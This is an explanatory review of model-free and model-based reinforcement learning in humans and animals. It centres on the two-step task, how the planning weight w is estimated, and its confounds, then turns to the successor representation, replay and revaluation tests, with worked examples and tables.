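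Even when neither explanation applies, persistent pressing may come from a strong habit or from weak goal-directed control. The difference matters for psychiatry because people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding after devaluation. Researchers first took this as a sign of excessive habits, but de Wit and colleagues favor weak goal-directed control as the explanation. In one study, patients' failures on the coin task were related to how well they knew which response produced which outcome, but not to how well they knew which response went with which signal.

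The last difficulty concerns what a habit is. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits store no values at all and grow by repetition alone, as in Thorndike's law of exercise. If H is the strength of a habit on a scale from 0 to 1, each repetition changes it by

H ← H + α(1 − H)

where α is a small learning rate. Doing something else in the same situation weakens the habit. The formula contains no reward. With α at 0.01, a habit that starts at zero reaches a strength of 0.63 after 100 presses and 0.99 after 500, whether the food is delicious or dull. Reward still matters indirectly, because it gives the animal a reason to repeat the action in the first place.

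The animal's behavior then depends on the strength of the habit, the value it expects from the action, and the weight it gives to each. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind to make simulated people behave more naturally. Each character carries out the action with the highest weighted sum of habit strength and expected value, and stress shifts the weight toward habit. A character under stress can therefore act more habitually even though its habits are no stronger.

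A value-free habit and a model-free learner produce the same behavior in extinction. They should differ once the lever delivers the unpleasant food again, because only the model-free learner has a stored value that the food can lower. The saline group in the amphetamine study slowed down then, as a model-free learner would, although the taste of the food could also have restored goal-directed control. Rats given eticlopride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, kept pressing as much as their controls. This is consistent with a value-free habit, but the drug may also have impaired their ability to learn from the unpleasant food.

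De Wit and colleagues cite three studies that compared people's model-free learning in a two-stage choice task with their performance after devaluation, and none found a relationship. Value-free habits could also explain this result.

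## The two-step task and the pattern it looks for

The two-stage choice task in these studies is called the two-step task. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* to look for model-based and model-free control in the same person at the same time. A devaluation experiment usually changes an outcome's value once. In the two-step task the values keep changing, so each trial works as a small revaluation test, and one session provides about 200 of them. Researchers have since given the task to neural networks and language models as well as people.

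### One trial

The participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. The choice leads to one of two screens, X or Y, each with its own color and pair of symbols. Choosing A leads to X 70% of the time and to Y 30% of the time. With B, these probabilities are reversed. Researchers call the likely result a common transition and the unlikely one a rare transition. The participant then picks one of the two symbols on the screen and wins either money or nothing. Each of the four symbols on the two screens has its own probability of winning.

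The transition probabilities never change, but the chances of winning drift. After every trial, the computer adds a random amount, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, to each of the four chances of winning and keeps them between 25% and 75%. Over 20 trials, a chance of winning typically moves by about 11 points.

The drift makes participants keep learning, so their next first-stage choice shows how they used the latest result. Without it, both kinds of learner would eventually settle on the same first symbol, as in the two-room example. The drift should also stop habits from gradually taking over, because in the 2005 theory changing rewards keep cached values uncertain. Daw and colleagues found no significant trend toward habit during the session.

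### A win after a rare transition

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each screen has only one symbol. All values start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting. The participant chooses A, reaches Y by a rare transition, and wins 1. Under either kind of control, the value of Y rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, while X stays at 0.5.

A planner combines these values with the transition probabilities:

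A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner therefore switches to B, the more reliable way back to Y. A model-free learner ignores the fact that A rarely leads there. If it gives its first choice full credit for the win, the value of A rises to 0.75 and the value of B stays at 0.5, so it chooses A again. After a common transition and a win, both learners would choose A again, which is why the task needs rare transitions.

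People may also do some of both. The hybrid model that Daw and colleagues used allows for this by taking a weighted average of the two values:

Q(A) = w × Q_MB(A) + (1 − w) × Q_MF(A)

Here Q_MB is the model-based value, Q_MF is the model-free value, and w is a number from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based). In the example, A is worth 0.75 − 0.175w and B is worth 0.5 + 0.175w. They are equal when w is about 0.71. A participant with a w of 0.6 gives more weight to planning than to past reward but still prefers A, because after the win A's model-free value is 0.25 higher than B's, while its model-based value is only 0.1 lower. So someone who repeats a choice after a rare win may still be planning.

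### The stay-probability pattern

Since people's choices are partly random, researchers look at how often a participant repeats the previous first-stage choice, which they call the stay probability. The hybrid model converts values into probabilities with the formula

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−β[Q(A) − Q(B)]))

where β measures how consistently the participant picks the option with the higher value. The table applies this formula to the example with a β of 5. The last column uses a w of 0.39, the median among the participants in 2011.

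| Previous trial | Model-free | Model-based | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Rare transition, win | 78% | 38% | 64% |
| Common transition, no win | 22% | 38% | 28% |
| Rare transition, no win | 22% | 62% | 36% |

The model-free learner's probability of staying depends only on whether it won, which is called a main effect of reward. For the planner, a win makes staying more likely after a common transition and less likely after a rare one, which is an interaction between reward and transition. The mixture shows both effects. Winning raises its stay probability from 28% to 72% after a common transition, but only from 36% to 64% after a rare one.

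*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes this mixed pattern as key evidence for model-free learning in humans, but it also explains how a planner that selects whole sequences of actions could produce a main effect of reward.

### Estimating the weight

Stay probabilities reflect only the previous trial. To use the whole session, researchers fit the hybrid model to each participant's choices. Its model-free part uses SARSA(λ), a relative of Q-learning that learns from the value of the action the participant takes next instead of the best one available. λ (lambda) sets how much of the final prediction error is applied immediately to the value of the first choice. With λ at 1, the first choice gets full credit, as in the example. If λ were 0, the value of A would not rise until the next time A led to Y, because credit would move back only one step at a time.

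To fit the model, a researcher runs it through the participant's choices and rewards, calculating the probability of each option before each choice. The researcher then searches for the settings that make the participant's whole sequence of choices most probable. In the example, the model gives staying with A a probability of 78% if w is 0 and 38% if w is 1, so staying lowers the estimate of w and switching raises it.

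A single trial provides little information about w, and the researcher has to estimate six other parameters from the same data. These are λ, a learning rate for each stage, a β for each stage, and a tendency to repeat the first choice regardless of reward.

### What the first participants did

In the 2011 experiment, 17 adults each played 201 trials in a brain scanner after practicing for 50 trials with different symbols. They knew that each first-stage symbol usually led to one particular screen, but not which one.

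Their choices showed a clear main effect of reward and a clear interaction between reward and transition. They also tended to repeat their first choice whatever had happened. The median w was 0.39, with the middle half of participants between 0.29 and 0.59. The median λ was 0.57, which in the example would raise the value of A to only 0.64, and a participant would switch to B once w exceeded about 0.59.

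The evidence for a mixture is stronger for the group than for individuals. Across all participants, the hybrid model fitted much better than either pure strategy. When Daw and colleagues tested each of the 17 participants separately, it fitted significantly better than the purely model-based version for 14 of them, but significantly better than the purely model-free version for only 5.

The scans gave some independent support for w as a measure of planning. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to prediction errors, reflected both model-based and model-free value, though Daw and colleagues had expected it to reflect only model-free learning. The model-based contribution tended to be larger in people with a higher w. They concluded that the two kinds of control might be more closely integrated in the brain than in the usual picture of two separate systems.

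### Why planning hardly pays

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found almost no relationship in the original task between how much a learner plans (w) and how much it wins. They simulated the hybrid learner with values of w from 0 to 1, combined with many learning rates and levels of randomness. Akam, Costa and Dayan had already reported that a purely model-based learner did no better than a purely model-free one.

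The first choice can make little difference to how often a participant wins. Suppose the best symbol on one screen wins 60% of the time and the best symbol on the other wins 50%. A participant who always picks the first-stage symbol that usually leads to the better screen wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57% of the time, while one who always picks the other first-stage symbol wins 53%.

Kool and colleagues identified five features of the task that reduce the benefit of planning. The probabilities of winning are too similar, and they drift slowly enough for a model-free learner to keep up. Rare transitions take a planner to the wrong screen 30% of the time. With two symbols on each screen, both screens are likely to have a reasonably good one. A single win or loss also gives little information about how good a symbol is. In the simulations, changing only one feature made little difference. Changing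 all five made the relationship between planning and reward about 230 times as strong, though it had started close to zero.

The new version has no rare transitions. Each trial begins with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple planet. An alien on each planet hands out between −4 and 5 points, and the amounts change quickly.

This version separates the two kinds of control by testing whether people apply what they learn from one pair of ships to the other. Suppose a participant takes a ship from the first pair to the red planet and earns 5 points, then sees the second pair on the next trial. A model-based learner knows which ship in the second pair also goes to the red planet and can choose it immediately, but a model-free learner has learned nothing new about either ship.

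Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online and analyzed data from 381, about half of whom played each version. Each person completed 125 trials. The table shows the results, including the average reward that a regression line predicts for purely model-free and purely model-based players.

| | Original task | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Median w | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between w and reward | 0.10 | 0.55 |
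| Predicted points per trial at w = 0 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Predicted points per trial at w = 1 | 0.525 | 1.25 |

In the new version, people who planned more earned more, as the simulations had predicted. The higher median w suggests that people also plan more when planning earns them more. However, the two versions differ in other ways, and Kool and colleagues acknowledge that reliable transitions or the threat of losing points might encourage planning whether or not it earns more.

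A disadvantage of the new version is that simple stay probabilities no longer separate a model-free learner from one that partly plans. After a good result, even a model-free learner is likely to return to the same planet when it sees the other pair of ships, because it has often learned from earlier trials that the ship that goes there is good too. Researchers therefore have to rely on the fitted w. When Kool and colleagues simulated 200 players and tried to recover their settings, the true and estimated w correlated at 0.68, which is good enough to compare groups but leaves considerable uncertainty about any one person.

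When the other pair of ships appeared after a good result, participants returned to the same planet less often than even a purely model-free learner would, although their fitted w indicated substantial planning. Kool and colleagues suggest that people may forget what they have learned about one pair while the other is on the screen.

If planning earns nothing extra in the original task, it is unclear why participants would plan. They may assume that planning helps because it does in everyday life, or because the experimenters explained the transitions. But in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, neither patients with brain damage nor healthy controls showed evidence of model-based planning in the two-step task. Both groups did better than chance, which suggests that they understood the rewards.

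Psychiatric researchers have nevertheless used versions of the task to measure differences between people. *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* (Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues, 2025) analyzed five datasets with 4,990 participants and found less planning among people with more compulsive and intrusive thoughts. The relationship was consistent but accounted for only about 1% of the variation in planning.

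### What shifts the balance

Planning seems to depend on mental resources that other tasks also need. In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) found that people relied more on model-free control while doing a demanding second task.

Practice can reduce this effect. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) showed participants two numbers during the first choice, one printed larger than the other. After the trial, participants had to remember which side had shown the larger number or the larger print. Among 22 people new to the two-step task, the memory task lowered w by an average of 0.12. Another 23 people practiced the two-step task alone for two days before trying both tasks together on the third. For them, the memory task had no detectable effect on w.

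The people who did both tasks from the start also improved, and their w during the double task rose by 0.32 between the first and third days. If practice simply turned planning into habit, w should have fallen. However, the second task still made the choices of people who had practiced the two-step task alone more random and less responsive to the latest reward. Practice may also have made other parts of the task easier, such as recognizing the symbols, which would leave more capacity for planning.

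Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, found that raising people's dopamine levels shifted their choices toward model-based control.

*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2017) reports two experiments in which people planned more when planning led to more accurate choices, especially when larger rewards were at stake. When planning and model-free control were equally accurate, larger rewards did not change how much people planned. A general increase in effort or excitement would not explain this, because it should have increased planning in both cases. The results suggest that people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes.

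In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) asked whether people can learn this without being told that planning helps. They used a version of the spaceship task with the same number of points at stake for both groups. For the first 125 trials, the pair of ships changed from the previous trial 80% of the time for one group and 20% of the time for the other. Frequent changes make planning more useful, because what a person learns about one ship must often guide a choice between two others. When the same pair keeps returning, repeating a successful choice works nearly as well. In simulations, a higher w went with higher earnings only when the pairs changed often, and even then the correlation was just 0.17.

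For the next 125 trials, both groups had the same mix of changes and repetitions. The 71 people who had seen frequent changes had an average w of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the 69 who had seen frequent repetitions. Because the groups now faced the same conditions, the difference suggests that they had carried over a way of choosing from the first half. But Held and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in how the previous result affected their next choice of planet. The evidence that one group planned more therefore comes from the fitted weights and depends on how well the hybrid model describes people's choices.

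## Other explanations of two-step behavior

Fitting the hybrid model produces a w between 0 and 1 for every participant, even those who choose in a way the model does not describe. For example, a participant may plan with a mistaken idea of how the task works, or follow a simple rule that happens to produce the same choices as planning. Researchers have worked out how such participants would choose in the two-step task, and the usual analysis misclassifies several types.

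### Planning with a mistaken model

Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, simulated planners that had the wrong model of the task. Some treated one first-stage symbol as unlucky, halving the value of whatever came next. Others learned much more from a result after a common transition (a learning rate of 0.8) than after a rare one (0.2), as a person might if they dismissed rare transitions as flukes.

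The simplified task from the previous section shows the effect of these mistakes, with the same settings except for the two special learning rates. At the start, a planner that treats A as unlucky values B at 0.5 and A at 0.25, so it chooses B 78% of the time. If B leads to Y as usual and the planner wins, B's advantage grows from 0.25 to 0.39. If B leads to X by a rare transition and the planner wins, it should favor A, the better route to X, but because it discounts anything it could win through A, B's advantage only shrinks from 0.25 to 0.24.

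The table shows how often each planner repeats its first choice, averaged over its choices of A and B.

| Previous trial | Correct model | Unlucky symbol | Learns less after rare transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | 62% | 73% | 69% |
| Rare transition, win | 38% | 62% | 45% |
| Common transition, no win | 38% | 54% | 31% |
| Rare transition, no win | 62% | 69% | 55% |

All three agents are pure planners, but in the last two columns a win makes staying more likely on average, which researchers normally take as the sign of model-free control. Feher da Silva and Hare fitted the hybrid model to 1,000 simulated agents of each type, and the fits wrongly indicated that both kinds of mistaken planner mixed model-based and model-free control.

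The researchers came to this idea while studying habits. In a short article also titled *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they explain that they found effects of reward that neither model-based nor model-free control could produce. They suspected that their participants were confused, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story about causes and effects. The signs of model-free learning then disappeared.

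The 2018 experiments used two such stories, one about magic carpets and one about spaceships, with 45 participants in all. Both stories explained the rare transitions. The probabilities were the same as in the original task, so planning earned no more reward than before. The median w was 0.76 with the magic carpets and 0.79 with the spaceships, compared with 0.39 in the 2011 experiment and 0.27 among Kool and colleagues' 206 participants, who played the original version. The interaction between reward and transition was 5.9 times as large as in Kool and colleagues' data. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) concluded that people with detailed instructions show little or no simple model-free influence.

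Winning still had some effect of its own in the spaceship version, but this effect did not look model-free either. Different first-stage displays in that version could have the same meaning. A model-free learner credits a win to the display it has just seen, so the win should matter less when the next display looks different. Winning had about the same effect whether or not the display changed, as it would if people were planning with a slightly wrong model.

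The comparison with earlier experiments has weaknesses. The groups were small and came from different laboratories, and a story may make a task more engaging as well as easier to understand. When other researchers later gave the magic-carpet version to 59 people, they again found a mixture of model-based and model-free behavior. Excluding people who had answered questions about the task incorrectly made no meaningful difference. Misunderstanding can therefore explain some of the apparent model-free influence, but probably not all of it.

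### Learning the task without instructions

Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia (2022) instead told people almost nothing at first. Their participants used arrow keys to choose between an upper and a lower circle. A circle on the left or right then lit up, and selecting it sometimes produced a coin. Each first choice led to its usual side 80% of the time. In most blocks of trials, one side paid 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these chances switched between blocks. Participants completed four sessions of 300 trials in a day, and most learned how the task worked only after the third.

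In the first session, the 67 healthy volunteers showed the typical model-free pattern: they tended to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded, with no significant evidence that the transition affected this tendency. The interaction between reward and transition grew with practice, but by the third session the hybrid model fitted significantly better than a purely model-free one for only 10 of the 67.

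The experimenters then explained the task to 41 of the people who still appeared model-free, and 21 of them began to show model-based control in the fourth session. Only one of 16 similar people who received no explanation did, so the extra practice in the fourth session cannot explain the change. Another 20 people played a slower version of the task. They also started out model-free, and only 3 of them showed model-based control by the third session, so the speed of the task was not the main problem either.

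People with obsessive-compulsive disorder gained less from uninstructed practice than the healthy volunteers did. But after the explanation, 15 of the 41 who had appeared model-free began to plan, and their model-based control increased about as much as the volunteers' had. A low score before instruction may therefore reflect difficulty discovering how a task works more than an inability to plan.

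Some people seem to know how the task works without using that knowledge to choose. Even in the first session, the healthy volunteers took an average of 399 milliseconds to press the second key after a common transition and 514 after a rare one, so they had some expectation of which circle would light up. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* reports a similar result in a standard two-stage task. People's mouse movements showed that they often knew exactly which screen was coming, but they did not use this knowledge when making their first choice. They may have had little reason to, since planning earns almost nothing extra in that task.

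Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues doubt that mistaken planning explains their participants' early behavior. The planners that Feher da Silva and Hare simulated show a strong interaction between reward and transition, but these participants showed no significant interaction. Winning also affected their choices from the start of the first session, before they had much chance to form even a mistaken model of the task. Three versions of a planner with mistaken beliefs fitted the data worse than the standard models did. But these participants had no instructions, and Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues accept that the results bear only indirectly on the original task, whose participants received an explanation beforehand.

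### Model-free learning that looks like planning

The opposite mistake is also possible. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) studied a simplified task like those being developed for animals, which may not plan unless planning earns them more reward. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, and each second-stage screen has a single option. One of these screens gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap from time to time. In simulations, the best planner was rewarded on 65% of trials and the best simple model-free learner on 59%, compared with 56% for both in the original task.

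But these changes also make a simple model-free learner look like a planner. A planner tends to stay after a win that follows a common transition or after no win that follows a rare one. Suppose X is currently the better screen, so A is the correct first choice. The chance that a trial ends in one of these two results is 80% if the learner chooses A and only 20% if it chooses B. A model-free learner usually chooses A when it already has a strong preference for A, and it is more likely to choose B when it has little preference either way. It therefore also tends to stay after these two results, but because of what it preferred before the trial began.

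Researchers can correct for this by adding a predictor to the regression for whether each choice was correct at the time. In the simulations, this removed the model-free learner's false interaction and reduced the planner's interaction by about a third, though it remained clear. Akam and colleagues found that the problem was very weak in the original task, so they do not think it undermines the earlier experiments with people.

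A learner that uses the last result as a cue is harder to detect. Suppose it distinguishes four situations, according to which screen it last saw and whether it won there, and stores separate values for A and B in each. If X and Y are equally likely to be the better screen before the trial, a win on X raises the chance that X is better to 80%. A wins on 68% of trials when X is better and 32% when Y is, so, ignoring the occasional swaps, choosing A after a win on X wins 0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 32% = 61% of the time. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

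| Last result | Wins after choosing A | Wins after choosing B | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win on X | 61% | 39% | A |
| No win on X | 39% | 61% | B |
| Win on Y | 39% | 61% | B |
| No win on Y | 61% | 39% | A |

A model-free learner can learn by trial and error the values of A and B after a win or a loss on X or Y. If it then chooses A, reaches Y by a rare transition and wins, it chooses B next, as a planner would. It also makes the planner's choice in the other three cases, all without predicting where A or B will lead.

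This learner responds only to the most recent trial, whereas a planner also responds to earlier trials, giving less weight to older ones. A regression that includes several past trials can therefore distinguish the two.

Akam and colleagues also simulated an agent that this regression cannot separate from a planner. It uses hidden-state inference, which means working out from recent results which unseen condition the task is in, in this case which screen currently gives more reward. If the agent starts by treating X and Y as equally likely to be better, one win on Y raises the probability it assigns to Y to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%, again ignoring swaps. It then follows a fixed rule, choosing A when X is probably better and B when Y is. The agent uses some information about how the task produces rewards, but it does not calculate where an action leads before choosing. When Akam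 and colleagues set each agent to get as much reward as possible, this one did about as well as the planner.

Model fitting could still distinguish the agents in the simulations, because the model that produced each agent's choices also fit them best. This helps only if researchers include hidden-state inference among the models they compare. A comparison limited to model-based and model-free learners would favor the model-based learner even when hidden-state inference had produced the choices.

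Changing the transitions makes it easier to distinguish planning from fixed rules. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task for mice in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. If A now usually leads to Y, a mouse that follows the old rule of choosing A after a win on X will usually reach the wrong screen. A planner that has noticed the change can still succeed by choosing B. Fixed rules of this kind therefore can't work over the long run.

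Changing the transitions during the task suits trained mice better than untrained people. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues tried this with 42 healthy volunteers, and most found the task too complex. Even explaining the task had no clear effect on their use of model-based control. The main experiment therefore used fixed transitions, so some of the few people who became model-based through practice alone could in principle have learned to use the last result as a cue.

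### Choosing a whole sequence

People may also decide on both choices before the trial begins. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine argued that this could account for all the apparent model-free control in the two-step task. For example, a participant might settle on "A, then the left symbol" and pick the left symbol on whichever screen appears, just as a practiced rat may complete a burst of lever presses without reconsidering each one.

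Suppose this participant reaches Y by a rare transition, picks the left symbol and wins. In the original task, every win ends with the same picture of money. The participant can therefore learn that "A, then left" leads to money without noting which screen came in between, and will be more likely to choose A again. This is planning, because the participant has a model of what each sequence leads to and chooses the sequence with the best expected result. But it produces the same response to a win after a rare transition as model-free control.

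*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* separates these explanations by replacing the single prize with a payoff from −5 to 5 points. A participant who still thought only in terms of final rewards would have to track 11 possible results for each of four second-stage choices, or 44 changing probabilities. Remembering the current value of each symbol on each screen is much simpler. If a planner who does this chooses A, reaches Y through a rare transition, and earns 5 points there, they credit the symbol they chose on Y. They then favor B, which usually leads to Y, even when choosing whole sequences. A model-free learner still favors A.

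In two experiments with tasks of this kind, participants showed signs of both model-free control over single choices and planning over whole sequences. Sequences therefore seem to be only part of the explanation. This conclusion assumes that people track the value of each symbol when there are many possible rewards. Participants could also misunderstand the transitions even with a wider range of points, so a planner who misunderstood them could still appear partly model-free.

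### How stable the scores are

Psychiatric studies often treat a participant's w as a lasting trait, which assumes that the person would get a similar score on another day. In *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019) examined how stable the task's measures are within a session and over time. To make the estimates more reliable, they fitted both choices and reaction times with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. A quick choice suggests a clear difference in value between the options, so reaction times add information to the choices.

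Unstable scores make the relationship between people's planning and their symptoms look weaker than it is. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but planning scores from two sessions correlate at only 0.5. Even with a perfect measure of symptoms, researchers would on average observe a correlation of 0.3 × √0.5, or about 0.21. More reliable scores would reduce this problem, but researchers still wouldn't know what the scores measure. A person who misunderstood the task in the same way every time could get the same w in every session.

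### Letting a small network find the strategy

All these analyses require researchers to think of the right strategy in advance. Instead, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained artificial neural networks to predict each subject's choices. A recurrent network carries information from one trial to the next in the activity of its units. These networks had very few units, often one to four, so they could summarize a subject's past in only a few numbers. Training determined how the last choice, screen and reward changed those numbers.

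Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 standard models, including model-free, model-based and hidden-state learners. The animal data came from two-stage tasks with fixed transitions (four rats and ten mice), a version with changing transitions (17 mice), and a simpler task in which only the rewards switched. The networks predicted choices better than every standard model in every dataset. Two units were enough for the rats, and four worked best for the mice in the version with changing transitions.

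The networks were more flexible than the standard models. Even those with one or two units had 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in the standard models. To check that the networks were not just fitting noise, Ji-An and colleagues tested every model on trials left out of training. They also fitted networks to choices simulated from standard models, and the networks predicted these choices about as well as the model that generated them, but no better. The networks' advantage with real animals therefore suggests that none of the standard models fully describes how the animals choose. The researchers also found patterns in the trained networks that the standard models miss, such as learning rates that vary and a tendency to repeat choices that depends on the animal's current state.

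The method normally needs 500 to 3,000 trials from each subject, far more than most people complete. So for human data, the researchers trained a large network on everyone's choices, then used its predictions to train a small network for each person. In data from 1,961 people who played the original two-step task, networks with 5 to 20 units predicted choices best, and those with two to four units predicted them better than standard models that tracked the same number of quantities.

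These results mean that when the model-based learner fits an animal's choices better than the model-free one, it is the better of two incomplete descriptions. But the networks do not show whether the animal plans, because they can predict its next choice well without performing the same calculation as the animal.

### What better tests can recover

Defenders of the two-step task can reply that researchers can now address most of these problems. Explaining the task with a clear story prevents many misunderstandings, regressions over several trials reveal the use of simple cues, and a range of possible rewards distinguishes model-free control from planning over sequences. Model fitting can also distinguish strategies that produce similar stay probabilities, provided the comparison includes the right models.

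But fixing one problem can make another worse. Bigger differences between the screens make planning worthwhile, but they also make the last win a more useful cue. Changing the transitions makes that cue unreliable, but can leave people too confused to plan. Detailed instructions help people form the right model, but then researchers can't observe whether people would have discovered it themselves.

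The newer spaceship task of Kool and colleagues has no rare transitions to misunderstand, but its routes never change, so with enough practice a person could learn which ship to choose after a good result with the other pair, without thinking about where the ships go. Early trials are better evidence of planning, because a person who already knows the routes can apply a result from one pair to the other before they have had time to learn such a rule.

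## Algorithms between the two, and revaluation tests that separate them

A learner that uses the last result as a cue can behave like a planner in the two-step task, but this strategy works only in tasks of that kind. Two more general methods give a learner some of a planner's flexibility without search at the moment of choice. The successor representation stores predictions of future states, and in replay the learner revisits past experience between choices and corrects its stored values. To tell these methods apart from planning, researchers have to change transitions as well as rewards, and control how much time the learner has before the test.

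### The successor representation

Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993. For each state, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit every state from then on, with later visits counting for less. These numbers form a matrix, M, with a row for each state the agent might be in and a column for each state it might visit. To find the value of a state, the agent takes that state's row, multiplies each entry by the reward in the corresponding state, and adds up the results. In matrix notation,

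V = MR

where R lists the reward in each state and V lists the values.

An agent that knows the one-step transitions can calculate M from them. Let T be the matrix of probabilities that one state follows another when the agent acts as it usually does. The probabilities for two steps ahead are then T², those for three steps are T³, and so on. Adding them up with the usual discount gives

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

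The identity matrix, I, counts the agent's presence in its current state, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. Millidge (2025) shows in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* that the last step sums a geometric series. With ordinary numbers, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … equals 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

The agent can also learn M from experience, without knowing T. After moving from state s to state s′, it applies the rule

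M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′,·) − M(s,·)]

The dot stands for a whole row, and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for state s and zeros elsewhere. Like Q-learning, this rule changes only what the agent has stored about the state it just left.

Carvalho and colleagues describe the successor representation as a compilation of the transition matrix. It keeps the expected totals but discards the individual transitions behind them. The agent can choose quickly because it needs only one multiplication and sum for each option. But the representation takes a lot of storage, with a million entries for a maze of 1,000 places.

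### Changing the rewards or the transitions

Suppose state 1 leads to state 3 and then state 5, which pays 10, while state 2 leads to state 4 and then state 6, which pays 1. With γ at 0.9, the row for state 1 contains 1 for state 1, 0.9 for state 3, 0.81 for state 5, and zeros elsewhere. State 1 is therefore worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and state 2 is worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, so any fully trained learner prefers to start in state 1.

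The experimenter now swaps the two rewards, so that state 5 gives 1 and state 6 gives 10, and retrains the learner, always starting it in state 3 or state 4. In another version, the rewards stay where they were, but state 3 now leads to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. Either way, state 2 has become the better place to start, but the learner has not returned to states 1 and 2 since the change.

| Learner | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 | Preferred start |
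|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards swapped: model-free | 8.1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Rewards swapped: successor representation | 0.81 | 8.1 | 2 |
| Rewards swapped: planner | 0.81 | 8.1 | 2 |
| Transitions swapped: model-free | 8.1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Transitions swapped: successor representation | 8.1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Transitions swapped: planner | 0.81 | 8.1 | 2 |

As in the two-room example, the model-free learner's values for the starting states are out of date. The successor representation handles swapped rewards because the row for state 1 still correctly predicts a visit to state 5, and the learner has updated the reward for state 5. When the transitions change, retraining corrects the rows for states 3 and 4, but the row for state 1 still wrongly predicts a visit to state 5. The planner works through individual transitions, so it uses the new ones wherever they occur.

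### Replay between choices

In Richard Sutton's Dyna method, an agent supplements real experience with remembered or simulated transitions and applies an ordinary model-free rule to each. After the retraining described above, a model-free learner has values of 0.9 for state 3 and 9 for state 4. If it then replays the move from state 1 to state 3 with a learning rate of 0.5, the value of state 1 falls from 8.1 halfway toward 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, to about 4.46. Replaying the move from state 2 to state 4 raises state 2 to the same value. A second replay of each move takes state 1 to 2.63 and state 2 to 6.28, and the learner now prefers state 2.

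When the learner is later offered the choice, it only looks up two stored values. Yet its first choice reflects a change it never experienced from the starting states, which counts as evidence of planning in such tests. The same replays produce the same result whether the experimenter swapped the rewards or the transitions, because the values of states 3 and 4 are the same in both cases.

Replay needs time and suitable memories. A learner that kept replaying the old move from state 3 to state 5 after the transitions had changed would undo some of its retraining. To avoid this, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) made the simulated agents in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* favor recent memories.

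In Tolman and Honzik's early maze experiments, rats ran once a day, so they had many hours between first finding food and the next run. If a rat replayed the successful run backward from the food during that time, a single pass could give every correct turn some value. A sudden drop in errors on day 12 therefore does not show that the rats worked out a route while they were in the maze.

### Which algorithms pass which tests

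In the table, passing the two-step test means making the planner's choice after a win that follows a rare transition.

| Test | Model-free | Successor representation | Replay | Planning at choice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent learning | Fails: exploring without reward leaves its values at zero | Passes: exploring teaches it which places each turn leads to | Passes if it replays enough of the route after finding food | Passes: it can trace a route to the food |
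| Outcome devaluation | Fails: the value of pressing has not changed | Passes: pressing predicts a food that is now worth little | Passes if it replays pressing with the food's new value | Passes: it looks up what pressing brings and what that is worth |
| Two-step task | Fails: it credits the first choice it made | Passes: the other choice predicts the winning screen more strongly | Passes if it replays both first choices before the next trial | Passes: it calculates which choice is likelier to reach that screen |
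| Transition revaluation | Fails: its values for the starting states are out of date | Fails: its predictions from the starting states are out of date | Passes if it replays moves from the starting states | Passes: it uses the new transition in its calculation |

Only the last test separates the successor representation from planning, and none of them separates planning from replay that has had enough time.

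Russek and colleagues confirmed much of this pattern in simulated mazes based on Tolman's. In their latent-learning maze, an agent first wandered at random. They then repeatedly placed it at the goal and rewarded it there, without letting it travel there from anywhere else. When they returned it to the start, an agent with a successor representation immediately had the shortest route. A model-free agent did not, even with one-step lookahead.

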